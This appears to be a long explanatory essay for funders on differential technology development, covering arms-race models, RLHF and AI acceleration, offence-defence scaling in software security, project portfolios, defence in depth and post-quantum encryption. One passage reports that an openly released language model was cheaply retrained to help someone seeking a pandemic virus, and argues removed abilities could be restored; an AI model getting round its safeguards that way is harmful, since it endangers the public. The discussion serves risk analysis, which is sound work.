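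In Stafford and colleagues' model, safety research is more useful between bitter enemies because they may already be willing to deploy their most dangerous weapons. Making those weapons safer then reduces the risk without changing anyone's decision to deploy them. However, greater enmity never lowers the total risk in the model, and often raises it.

In the model, a close race can also be less dangerous than one with a clear leader. If enmity is high and the laggard has a reasonable chance of winning with inferior technology, it deploys that technology at full risk. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely. But if the laggard is too weak to have much chance, or cares less about losing, it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

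A related model is less reassuring about close races. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, examined what happens when states learn about each other's capabilities. States that discover a wide gap compete less, while those that discover they are close drastically reduce safety to win. A government would be unwise to help a rival catch up based on either model alone.

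The results of both models are deduced from assumptions, and nobody has measured the thresholds at which real governments would deploy. Stafford and colleagues also assume that states know the risks, and they focus on the least dangerous equilibrium when several are possible. They suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety work on a powerful weapon until it reduces the risk substantially, or work on a less powerful version that states could adopt instead. Their example is fully autonomous robotic weapons, which major military powers were still holding back from in 2022 because they feared horrific mistakes. A partial improvement in safety could have persuaded those powers to go ahead too early.

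### AI safety research that speeds up AI

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Paul Christiano began developing RLHF for alignment in the mid-2010s. It made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that this was crucial to ChatGPT's success, which then helped start a heavily funded race towards superintelligence.

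Nielsen thinks the pattern will continue. AI companies pay for alignment because customers and governments want well-behaved products, and those products bring in money for more powerful systems. He also argues that the protection is fragile. He cites a 2023 experiment by Kevin Esvelt's group, which spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly released language model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Nielsen later made the same point about Evo 2, a biological model whose developers excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. He is nearly certain that somebody could restore the missing ability by training the model on those viruses.

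Nielsen believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong. Both of his examples of fragile safeguards involve models that anyone can download and retrain, so they are weaker evidence about models that stay on their developers' computers. However, he expects armies and other organisations to build versions without safeguards anyway.

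Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). The disagreement is partly about what would have happened without RLHF, since another method might soon have made chatbots polite enough to sell. One participant in the discussion below the essay accepted that ChatGPT might have raised total investment in AI by 2 to 5 per cent, and guessed that this would bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, but thought ChatGPT had also sped up AI in other ways. The estimate is a guess from early in the boom, and it doesn't show how much of ChatGPT's effect was due to RLHF.

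Researchers sometimes defend such work by saying that it advances alignment more than it advances capabilities. *A note about differential technological development* rejects this defence because some research has to happen in sequence, and adding people doesn't speed it up. Suppose human-level AI is 26 years away and the necessary sequence of alignment research will take 25. A project that brings the AI forward by two years leaves only 24 years for that research, which is too few, even if the project also produces a lot of useful alignment work that others could have done in parallel. The argument is much weaker if the project shortens the sequence, or if researchers can only take the later steps once they have more advanced systems to study.

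Measurements of AI safety research mostly address the narrower question of whether better scores on safety tests reflect anything beyond more capable AI. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. It then measured how closely results on each safety test correlated with that score, counting higher safety results as better. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

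| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

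A company could therefore improve its ETHICS score just by training a larger model, and then advertise the result as progress on safety. On sycophancy, by contrast, the more capable models did worse. The models tested are now old, so the correlations may have changed. The results also don't show whether safety research speeds up AI, but a funder can use them to spot a project whose measure of success would have improved anyway.

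Some safety methods seem to have little effect on a model's capabilities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to a model's original training data to make it better aligned, with only a marginal effect on its general abilities. Developers call the loss of ability from a safety method a "safety tax", and they are more likely to adopt a method when the tax is low. But a method that makes a model more useful may also speed up the AI race.

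### When people can foresee the effects

Sandberg is more hopeful than Nielsen about predicting a technology's effects, although he has collected some predictions that were badly wrong. When Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Maxim replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that would not reflect radar. He was told the research had no significant military or economic value, and military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop the stealth bomber.

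Sandberg thinks prediction is generally easier under any of three conditions:

- **The risk comes from a defining feature.** Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so people could foresee the destructive power of nuclear weapons long before anyone built them. Research that makes a dangerous virus more transmissible has an equally obvious risk.
- **The technology improves in small steps.** People can extrapolate from earlier versions. The steady fall in the cost of reading DNA suggests that keeping one's genome private will become nearly impossible.
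- **The technology spreads slowly or unevenly.** People can then observe the harm in one place before it appears everywhere, as happened with cars.

Ufimtsev's work is a counterexample because the censors were looking for military uses and had a strong incentive to find them. But it met none of the conditions well. The danger came from what aircraft designers could do with the results, which was not obvious from the research itself. There were no earlier stealth aircraft to extrapolate from, and once the work was published, the Soviet Union could not control who used it.

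Even a risk that comes from a defining feature can be hard to estimate in advance. Nielsen gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The bomb's designers knew it was destructive, but they expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would be inert. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation.

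Sandberg's conditions also work better for a technology's physical effects than for people's responses to them. Engineers can estimate how many warheads a shield will stop, but not how a government frightened by the shield will respond. Partly for this reason, Nielsen wants several independent groups to regularly assess whether a technology is protective. Sandberg observes that people who disagree about a technology's consequences often agree more about what would make it safer.

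### Questions for a funder

A funder considering a single project, before looking at how it interacts with others, could ask:

- Which danger will this reduce, for whom, and what result would show that it had failed?
- What could a hostile owner do with it, and how cheaply could somebody remove the protection?
- How would a rival respond if it assumed the worst about the owner's intentions?
- How much more risk would users have to take to cancel the benefit, and is anyone holding back now who would go ahead if the danger were slightly smaller?
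- Will the work make the dangerous technology more useful or bring it forward, and would that have happened anyway?
- Does it mainly strengthen the companies developing the dangerous technology, or does it help the rest of society to govern and defend itself? Nielsen proposes this as a test for people working on AI safety.
- Who outside the project will check the answers, and when will they check them again?

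## Whether defence gains on attack as both improve

A technology that protects people today may stop protecting them as attackers improve, and the same advance often helps both sides. For example, a program that finds flaws in software can help a company repair its products or help a criminal break into them. Before paying for such a program, a funder needs some idea of whether defence becomes more or less effective against attack as both improve.

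### What the balance measures

The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. If a state needs $3 million of forces to invade a neighbour that has spent $1 million on defence, the balance is 3 to 1 in the defender's favour. The political scientist Robert Jervis introduced the concept in 1978 to judge how likely states are to fight, and later writers have applied it to cyberattacks and biology.

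Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that a single ratio contains a hidden assumption. If $3 million just offsets $1 million, then $6 million must just offset $2 million, and so on at every scale. They drop this assumption and describe a conflict by a function F(A, D), which is the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. They derive two measures from it:

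- The ratio for success is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that would give the attacker a chosen level of success.
- The success from a ratio is how well the attacker does when the two investments stand in a fixed proportion, such as one to one.

A higher figure on either measure means attacking is easier, and both can rise or fall as spending grows. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat each balance as specific to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. They leave out the advantage of striking first, which caused much of the trouble with missile shields.

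Other writers use the term more loosely. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that it can also refer to the damage attacks do, the influence a state gains by threatening them, or inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords.

These measures can give different results for the same attack. Stuxnet was an American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Attack had the advantage in the sense that the attackers got in, using four flaws in Windows that its developers didn't know about. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) analysed the operation's costs and benefits. According to a Belfer Center brief on the analysis, Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and was relatively ineffective, so defence had the advantage on cost and damage. Slayton adds that any such calculation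 has to include what the operation was worth to each side. A government might willingly spend more than the damage it causes if it badly wants to delay a rival's bomb. According to a review published by ISSF, Stuxnet is probably an outlier. That is a good reason not to generalise from it about cyberattacks, but it still shows that the question of who has the advantage can have several correct answers.

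### The scaling argument

Garfinkel and Dafoe's main result is that growth on both sides often helps the attacker at first and the defender later, which they explain with a model of software flaws.

A zero day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a product has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each searching at random and independently, and the defender repairs everything it finds. Each flaw the attacker finds has a D/N chance of being found by the defender too, so the attacker can expect to have A × (1 − D/N) usable flaws.

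If both sides find the same number, x, of the N flaws, the attacker can expect to find x × (1 − x/N) that the defender has not repaired. Better tools raise the first factor, because the attacker finds more flaws, and lower the second, because the defender has already repaired more of them. The number of unrepaired flaws the attacker finds therefore rises until each side finds half the flaws, then falls to zero when both find them all. The table gives this number for a product with 100 flaws.

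| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws the attacker can expect | Flaws the attacker must find to expect one usable flaw | Chance the attacker has at least one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 | nearly 100% |
| 50 | 25 | 2 | nearly 100% |
| 90 | 9 | 10 | nearly 100% |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 99% |
| 100 | 0 | no number is enough | 0% |

When both sides improve from finding 10 flaws to finding 50, the attacker's stock of usable flaws nearly triples. When they improve again from 50 to 90, it falls back to 9, and the attacker has to do five times as much work for each usable flaw. But the last column hardly changes, because even when each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker has no usable flaw only if both sides happen to miss the same one.

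The result is therefore much less comforting if one flaw is enough to cause a disaster, because the defender gains very little until its search is almost perfect. The number of usable flaws is a better guide when each flaw allows only limited harm, or when a break-in requires several flaws in a row, as Stuxnet's did.

Defenders can add layers of protection so that an attacker needs several flaws to get through. If each layer independently stops nine attacks in ten, three layers let through one in 1,000, and three more would offset a thousandfold increase in the number of attacks. If attackers become so much faster that each layer stops only half, it takes ten layers to let through only about one in 1,000. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) similarly finds that the chance of a breach depends more on the relative speed of attack and defence than on the number of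 attacks. In practice, though, layers are rarely independent, since one stolen administrator password may open several of them.

### The same pattern on land, and where it breaks down

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same rise and fall in a model of invasion. An attacker can cross a border at any of ten points. Each point has room for at most one division, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. If each side has two divisions, the defender has to spread them thinly, with a fifth of a division at each point. The attacker sends a full division to each of two points, and after losses 1.2 divisions get through. If each side has five divisions, the defender can put half a division at each point, enough to stop a full division.

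The Maginot Line is a rough historical example. France fortified part of its eastern border before the Second World War but didn't extend the line along Belgium, partly because of the cost, and the successful German plan depended on that gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defenders would plausibly have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

They give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern. Full protection of any one point must stop attacks there. The defender must eventually be able to fully protect every point. Before then, the attacker must be able to find poorly protected points. Finally, the attack as a whole must fail unless it succeeds at one or more points.

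Missile defence probably fails the condition about protecting every point. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting. If the attacker fires 10 missiles, two get through on average, and if both sides fire 100, 20 get through. Growth on both sides therefore helps the attacker at every level. It would start to help the defender only if the ship could fire enough interceptors to block every path, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible because the interceptors would get in one another's way. They think defensive drones could more plausibly block every path because they can hover, coordinate and each take on several attackers.

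### Which assumptions carry the result

The software model assumes that the number of flaws is fixed, but real products keep changing. If a defender has found 90 of 100 flaws and the next version adds 50, the number still unknown to it rises from 10 to 60. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this, and say the long run decisively favours defenders only if they find a large majority of flaws and find them faster than programmers introduce new ones.

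*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws that keep arriving. In one example, AI quadruples the rates of flaw arrival, attack and defence, and the typical number of open flaws stays the same. If only the attackers use AI, the number of open flaws rises substantially.

The defender also does better when the two sides find the same flaws. If each finds 50 flaws out of 100, the attacker has 25 usable ones when the searches are independent, none when they turn up identical flaws, and 50 when they don't overlap at all. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may overlap more than human researchers do, which would help defenders. They also cite Eric Rescorla, who argued that attackers are unlikely to have rediscovered the flaws that defenders find. The most sophisticated analysis they knew of supported Rescorla without settling the question, but it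 dates from 2017 and so mostly reflects human searching. If the defender's tools can't detect 20 of the 100 flaws, an attacker with a different method can find all 20 however much the defender spends.

The model's weakest assumption is probably that a flaw becomes harmless once the defender finds it. Somebody still has to write a patch that works and get it installed. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) explicitly assumes that the defender fixes each reported flaw by the next round and that no fix is later undone.

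The flaw model can allow for slow repair. If each side finds x of the N flaws, and defenders repair in time only a share *r* of those they find, the attacker can expect x × (1 − *r*x/N) usable flaws. When *r* is 80 per cent and both sides find all 100 flaws, the attacker can still expect 20. When *r* is 50 per cent or less, every improvement in tools that both sides share gives the attacker more usable flaws.

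The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes an American government contest in which AI systems found 77 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 61 per cent. An attacker who used the same systems and found the same flaws would have had only the unpatched 16 per cent left to exploit. Many organisations do worse than that, even when patches already exist. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a survey in which only 32 per cent of UK businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

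Two recent models are consistent with Garfinkel and Dafoe, but together they suggest that the point at which defence starts to gain on attack depends at least as much on repairing flaws as on finding them. In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), flaws are found faster than people can sort and repair them, so faster discovery alone is not enough to protect an organisation. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds that the expected number of successful exploits stays finite only if discovery and patching both grow faster than attacker activity.

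### The case that attackers keep the advantage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that AI often favours attackers in the two areas where attacks could do the most damage. In biology, they say, cures will lag behind new threats because they are slow and complicated to develop, and a pathogen copies itself in the meantime. Many long-standing viruses still have no cure.

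Their other area is critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, where software may go unpatched for years or decades. Some of these systems can't stop running long enough for an update. Others depend on old software for compatibility, or on a developer that has gone out of business. Hendrycks and his co-authors contrast them with the Chrome browser, which is updated often and can be more resilient.

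Both arguments fit the scaling model. A water company that can't install patches has a very low *r*. A health service that can identify a virus but not treat it doesn't meet the condition that full protection at one point stops the attack there. The disagreement with a more optimistic reading of Garfinkel and Dafoe is about whether these conditions hold. For infrastructure, there is strong evidence that repair is slow.

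The evidence for biology is thinner. *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), a RAND study by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, describes broad asymmetries between attackers and defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), guided by more than 100 experts, states that this study suggests attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

### Which technologies to spread and which to restrict

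Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that dual-use technology should spread widely if it favours defenders, but not if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes a similar but older argument about publishing information, in which the legal scholar Peter Swire compares open-source software with a minefield. An army gains almost nothing by publishing a map of its mines, but publishing code tends to help defenders, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and programmers can fix the ones that outsiders report.

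The rule is sensible, but it treats the balance between attack and defence as a fixed property of a technology, while the scaling model implies that the balance can change as the technology improves. If both sides have a program that finds a tenth of a product's flaws, modest improvements to it help attackers, but once it finds nearly all of them and repairs keep up, further improvements help defenders. A government applying the rule would have to judge how good the technology is now, how fast people can act on its results, and when to reassess.

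A middle option between spreading a technology and restricting it is to give it to defenders first. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that large American firms with early access to an AI model through Project Glasswing discovered and fixed more flaws before attackers exploited them. But someone has to decide which defenders to include. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that a country's enemies may attack it with the most advanced AI while its own defenders lack access because of the price or another state's export controls.

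A head start may also help less in some fields. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that the balance between attack and defence matters most when a field nears a ceiling on performance, because the leading developers can no longer rely on having better systems than everyone else. Even below the ceiling, a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one.

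It is already too late to restrict some biological AI tools, because a government can't recall copies that people have downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that rated 23 per cent of the highest-performing AI tools for biology as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source. Governments can still restrict later and more powerful tools.

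### What researchers know about AI's effect

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in cyberattacks, and that AI is particularly good at finding software flaws and writing malicious code. It finds no clear evidence that AI has made attacks more frequent or more severe overall. Reported attacks have increased, but better detection could explain some of the rise. In biology, AI matches or beats experts on many tests of relevant knowledge, but studies of how much it helps people with practical work have had mixed results. Legal limits and secrecy make such studies hard to run.

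AI has improved a great deal since the report was published in February 2026, but the report's explanation of why the balance is hard to predict has held up better. The outcome depends partly on decisions about access to models, research funding and standards. For example, defenders of critical systems, unlike attackers, need some assurance that an AI tool is reliable before they adopt it.

Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, then asked how AI might change each one. For example, attackers need only one success and can choose when to strike, while defenders design the systems and can monitor them. Defenders can also run large AI models locally, whereas intruders have to work quietly with limited resources. Lohn concludes that no single answer is possible, because AI will help some aspects of defence and harm others. His assessments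 of the individual arguments are his own judgements rather than measurements, and he describes them as preliminary.

Some of those judgements are still useful to a funder. Lohn points out that installing a patch often takes much longer than writing it, so he sees more opportunity in using AI to test updates than to write them. He also warns that faster repair could make a crisis more dangerous, because an attacker who expects to lose access to a flaw soon has a reason to use it now.

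Contests between AI agents give more direct evidence, but the result depends on the measure. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that across 23 contests, defending agents patched 54.3 per cent of flaws, while attacking agents gained initial access 28.3 per cent of the time. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which analysed these contests, found no statistically significant difference once it required defenders to keep their services running as well, or to prevent every intrusion, and interprets this as near-parity. With so few contests, a real advantage for either side could have gone undetected. The contests also left out the delays that hospitals and power companies face in installing patches.

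### Where money spent on defence is likely to last

The early part of the scaling curve describes what happens when both sides improve together, so it is not a reason to avoid funding defence. In the flaw model, each additional flaw the defender repairs always reduces the attacker's expected stock of usable flaws by A/N, the share of all flaws that the attacker has found. If the attacker has found 10 of the 100 flaws, one more repair removes a tenth of a usable flaw on average. If the attacker has found 90, it removes nine-tenths, so repairs are worth more against a stronger attacker. The curve is, however, a reason not to fund a tool that attackers will soon have too, in a field where defenders are far from covering everything or can't act on what they find.

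The most promising fields are those where defenders can fix every weakness, or at least fix them faster than new ones appear. A repaired flaw stays repaired unless somebody reintroduces it, so the money spent on the repair keeps its value. An interceptor on a warship is a worse investment in this respect, because the attacker can offset it by buying more missiles, and the defender then has to keep buying more interceptors.

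How a funder defines what a defence must cover can make a large difference. Nobody can prepare a separate treatment for every pathogen that someone might design, but pathogens enter the body by only a few routes, and cleaner indoor air protects against many pathogens at once. A defender can also sometimes remove a weakness instead of guarding it. Lohn's example is internet voting, which would be convenient but is so hard to secure that a government may do better not to offer it.

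A funder should also consider who would have to install the protection. A browser company that can update its users' software within days will get lasting value from a better flaw-finding tool. A water company with unpatched machines from a bankrupt supplier would get little from it, and money to replace the machines would probably protect its customers for longer.

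## Choosing projects whose effects depend on each other

Finding software flaws and installing patches are worth little without each other, so a funder who assessed them separately might reject both. Sandberg suggests treating a portfolio of technologies as "a system with internal interactions", which means looking for groups of projects that reduce risk together.

### How a technology portfolio differs from an investor's

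Investors spread their money so that one bad investment doesn't lose them everything. If two shares are equally volatile and their prices move independently, splitting money equally between them is about 29 per cent less volatile than holding either alone. But the expected return is the average of the two shares' expected returns, because buying shares in one company doesn't normally change how well another company does.

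Technologies change one another's value. The interaction between two projects is the benefit of doing both, minus the sum of the benefits of doing each alone. It is positive when the projects make each other more valuable, and negative when they do the same job or interfere with each other.

Spreading money can therefore be a mistake. Suppose the defences against two dangers each have two essential parts, and a funder can afford only two parts. If the funder follows the investor's rule and buys one part of each defence, neither defence will work. Buying both parts of one defence would at least deal with one danger.

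### Ways that projects interact

Some technologies are prerequisites for others. The telegraph required electricity. Computers needed some kind of switch, but Sandberg points out that relays, vacuum tubes or transistors would all work in principle. A funder who hopes to delay a danger by holding back a prerequisite should check whether the danger could arise without it. Sometimes the danger is a prerequisite for the protection. Researchers can't design a vaccine for a particular new virus until they have the virus or its genetic sequence, so delaying the virus would also delay the vaccine.

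Complementary technologies make each other more useful. For example, a test for a new disease complements a drug that works only in the first days of infection, because doctors need the test to know whom to treat. Several measures against epidemics work only in combination.

Other projects are alternatives, so having one makes the other less valuable. Petroleum products, for example, made whale oil unnecessary. Two vaccines against the same virus are also alternatives, although the second is still useful as a backup. Economists call such goods substitutes, but Sandbrink and colleagues use "substitute" to mean a technology that replaces the risky technology itself.

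A shared enabler speeds up both a danger and the protection against it. Sandberg imagines a history in which people developed space rockets before they discovered radioactivity. Humanity might then have settled beyond Earth before it had nuclear weapons, which would have made extinction in a nuclear war much less likely. But rockets would also have been ready to carry the first nuclear warheads, so a nuclear war might have been more destructive.

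Projects also compete for people and money. A technology that arrives early can draw investment away from others. It can also set standards, build a network of users, and shape public attitudes and regulation in ways that make it hard for a later technology to catch on. Sandberg expects researchers to welcome new funding for protective work, but he thinks the strategy will meet opposition wherever a gain for one field means a loss for another.

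### A model of the unprotected period

A simple model can show how much these interactions matter. Let *h* be the hazard rate and *g* the length of the unprotected period in years. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of getting through the period without a catastrophe is exp(−*hg*), so the risk is:

1 − exp(−*hg*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the danger arrives in year 10, protection arrives in year 20, and the hazard rate in between is 2 per cent a year. The risk over those ten unprotected years is 18.1 per cent.

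Now suppose that protection starts only when both a way to detect an attack and a countermeasure are available, and that each is due in year 20. One project would bring detection forward by four years, and another would do the same for the countermeasure. A third project, better laboratory security, would not change either date but would reduce the hazard rate by a tenth.

| Projects funded | Protection arrives | Hazard rate | Risk of catastrophe |
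|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 20 | 2% | 18.1% |
| Detection or countermeasure alone | Year 20 | 2% | 18.1% |
| Laboratory security alone | Year 20 | 1.8% | 16.5% |
| Laboratory security and either part | Year 20 | 1.8% | 16.5% |
| Detection and countermeasure | Year 16 | 2% | 11.3% |
| All three | Year 16 | 1.8% | 10.2% |

A funder who ranks the projects one at a time will put laboratory security at the top, because the other two seem to achieve nothing. If there is enough money for two projects, this ranking leads to a risk of 16.5 per cent, while the best pair would reduce it to 11.3 per cent. The funder has to compare sets of projects, because even if they recalculate after each purchase, the first half of the defence will still look worthless.

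Detection and the countermeasure matter equally here only because they are due at the same time. If the countermeasure were already due in year 17, the detection project would bring protection forward to that year and cut the risk to 13.1 per cent, while speeding up the countermeasure would not reduce the risk at all. A funder therefore needs to know which essential part will arrive last.

If either detection or the countermeasure gave full protection on its own, advancing one would reduce the risk to 11.3 per cent, and advancing the other as well would add nothing. A protective project can also increase the risk by competing with another for staff. If the detection project hired specialists away from the countermeasure and delayed it by two years, protection would arrive in year 22 and the risk would rise to 21.3 per cent.

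Comparing sets of projects quickly gets difficult, since thirty projects can form more than a billion sets. But most projects have little effect on each other, so a funder can sort them by the danger they address, list the essential parts of each defence, and compare a few complete sets.

Complements also create a problem when there are several funders, because a defence in two parts works only if both are funded. If each part has an even chance of finding a funder, and the funders decide independently, both parts get money only a quarter of the time. Each funder may also decline because its part is worthless alone. They could avoid this with conditional promises, in which each agrees to pay for one part if somebody else pays for the other.

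### Advances that speed up both danger and protection

A shared enabler that brings the danger forward by *a* years and protection forward by *b* years changes the unprotected period from *g* to *g* + *a* − *b*. The enabler reduces the risk if *b* is larger than *a*. In the example, an advance that brought the danger forward by two years and protection by six would shorten the period to six years and cut the risk to 11.3 per cent. If it brought the danger forward by four years and protection by two, the period would be twelve years and the risk 21.3 per cent.

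This rule is easy to misapply when protection has several parts. Suppose automated laboratories would bring the danger forward from year 10 to year 8 and the countermeasure from year 20 to year 14, but would not help detection. Whether the automation is protective depends on what else the funder pays for, even though it brings the countermeasure forward by more years than the danger.

| Other projects funded | Risk without automation | Risk with automation |
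|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 21.3% |
| Countermeasure | 18.1% | 21.3% |
| Detection | 18.1% | 14.8% |
| Detection and countermeasure | 11.3% | 14.8% |

With no other projects, automation raises the risk because protection still has to wait for detection. If the funder also speeds up detection, automation lowers the risk, because the countermeasure would otherwise delay protection. But if the funder is already speeding up both detection and the countermeasure, automation raises the risk again, because it brings the danger forward while protection still has to wait until year 16 for detection. Automation's effect depends on the rest of the portfolio, so a label such as "defensive" can't describe it.

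An enabler may also raise the hazard rate by making the danger available to more people. If the hazard rate rises above 3.3 per cent, shortening the unprotected period from ten years to six increases the overall risk. An enabler that brings both dates forward equally leaves the risk unchanged in the model, but in practice it would leave less time for work that AI or a better instrument may not speed up, such as building factories and training staff.

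### When nobody knows the dates

The model has so far treated arrival dates as known. Suppose instead that detection and the countermeasure are each equally likely to arrive in year 16 or year 24, independently of each other. Each still arrives in year 20 on average, but protection requires both, and there is a three-in-four chance that at least one won't arrive until year 24. The expected date for protection is therefore year 22.

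| Projects funded | Risk with known dates | Risk with uncertain dates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 21.1% |
| Detection alone | 18.1% | 19.6% |
| Laboratory security alone | 16.5% | 19.3% |
| Laboratory security and detection | 16.5% | 17.8% |
| Detection and countermeasure | 11.3% | 14.6% |

Advancing one part alone now has some value, because that part might otherwise have arrived last. It had no value in the earlier example because both parts were certain to arrive at exactly the same time. But a funder who ranked projects separately would still put laboratory security first and miss the best pair.

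Uncertainty has the opposite effect on alternatives. If either part gave full protection, people would need only the earlier one, and the expected date would be year 18. This is a reason to fund two approaches to the same problem when nobody knows which will succeed, even though the second looks redundant.

It is often also uncertain when the danger will arrive. Bringing protection forward by a year helps only if the danger would otherwise have arrived first, so the benefit is roughly the hazard rate multiplied by the chance that the danger arrives first. For example, if protection is due in year 20 and the danger is equally likely to arrive in year 5 or year 25, advancing protection by four years reduces the average risk by 3.1 percentage points. All of that benefit comes from the early case, which a funder who plans around the average date, year 15, can easily overlook.

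### Layers of protection and common causes of failure

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and recover. To find the chance that a given danger causes extinction, multiply together its chances of getting through each layer, given that it has got through the ones before. If those chances are 20, 10 and 5 per cent, the chance of extinction is 0.1 per cent.

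Halving any one of the three probabilities halves the total risk. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors therefore advise funders to ask which probability they could halve most often, rather than which they could reduce by the most percentage points. A probability close to 100 per cent is usually hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for example, the damage will almost certainly be global, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies than on trying to contain the impact.

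They conclude that a large budget should usually cover all three layers, because the cheap improvements to any one layer run out. A small budget may be spent before that happens, so it can make sense to put it all into one layer.

Layers interact differently from the essential parts of a single defence. Halving one probability in the example removes 0.05 percentage points of risk, but halving a second removes only another 0.025, so each improvement makes the other less valuable. Detection and the countermeasure each made the other more valuable. A funder who thinks of everything as a "layer" may stop after buying detection, believing that detection alone provides some protection.

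Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge leaving out interactions between layers. They point out that travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment but might also hinder terrorists. They also warn about risk factors, such as regional wars, that may never threaten extinction themselves but weaken several layers at once.

Their historical example is aviation's deadliest accident, the 1977 collision of two airliners on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced planes to divert there. Separate routes for taxiing and take-off would normally have prevented a collision, but the airport was too congested to use them.

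A common cause of failure can easily matter more than the strength of each layer. If three otherwise independent layers each stop nine attacks in ten, a 1 per cent chance of an event that disables all of them raises the chance that all three fail from 0.1 to about 1.1 per cent. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would lower the chance of total failure only to 1.01 per cent, but halving the chance of the shared event would lower it to 0.6 per cent. The investor's advice to look for bets that don't fail together applies here, and following it sometimes takes little effort. For example, Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors suggest not storing the plan for a power cut on a computer.

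### Encryption that resists quantum computers

Sandberg considers quantum-resistant encryption a clear example of differential technology development. Much of the internet relies on public-key encryption, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network. Its security depends on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that ordinary computers would take far too long to solve at the sizes now recommended. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them quickly. The threat is much smaller when both sides already share a secret key, and *Operationalising Post Quantum TLS* (2026) notes that longer keys are then enough.

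The unprotected period begins before the quantum computer exists, because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them once the machine is ready. This strategy is known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The White House executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gives it as one of its reasons for acting.

Michele Mosca, a mathematician, expressed the resulting deadline as an inequality, which *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) sets out. X is the number of years the data must stay confidential, Y is the number of years it will take to move to new encryption, and Z is the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old kind. An organisation needs to act when:

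X + Y > Z

Suppose a company must keep its messages secret for 10 years and needs 5 years to migrate to new encryption, and a computer able to break its current encryption will arrive in 12 years. Secrecy and migration time add up to 15 years, 3 more than the time until the computer arrives, so messages sent in the last 3 years of the migration will still be sensitive then. For a hospital with the same migration time whose records must stay secret for 25 years, the excess is 18 years. That covers everything it sends during the 5-year migration and everything it sent in the previous 13 years. Migration can't protect those older messages, because an adversary may already have recorded them.

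Mosca's inequality identifies which data is exposed to future quantum decryption, but not whether an adversary would find it worth stealing. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) adds the adversary's costs of storing the traffic and running the quantum computer. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* links the quantum risk to each asset with the risk of ordinary theft. These risks interact because post-quantum encryption does little to protect a file that someone is likely to steal by other means first.

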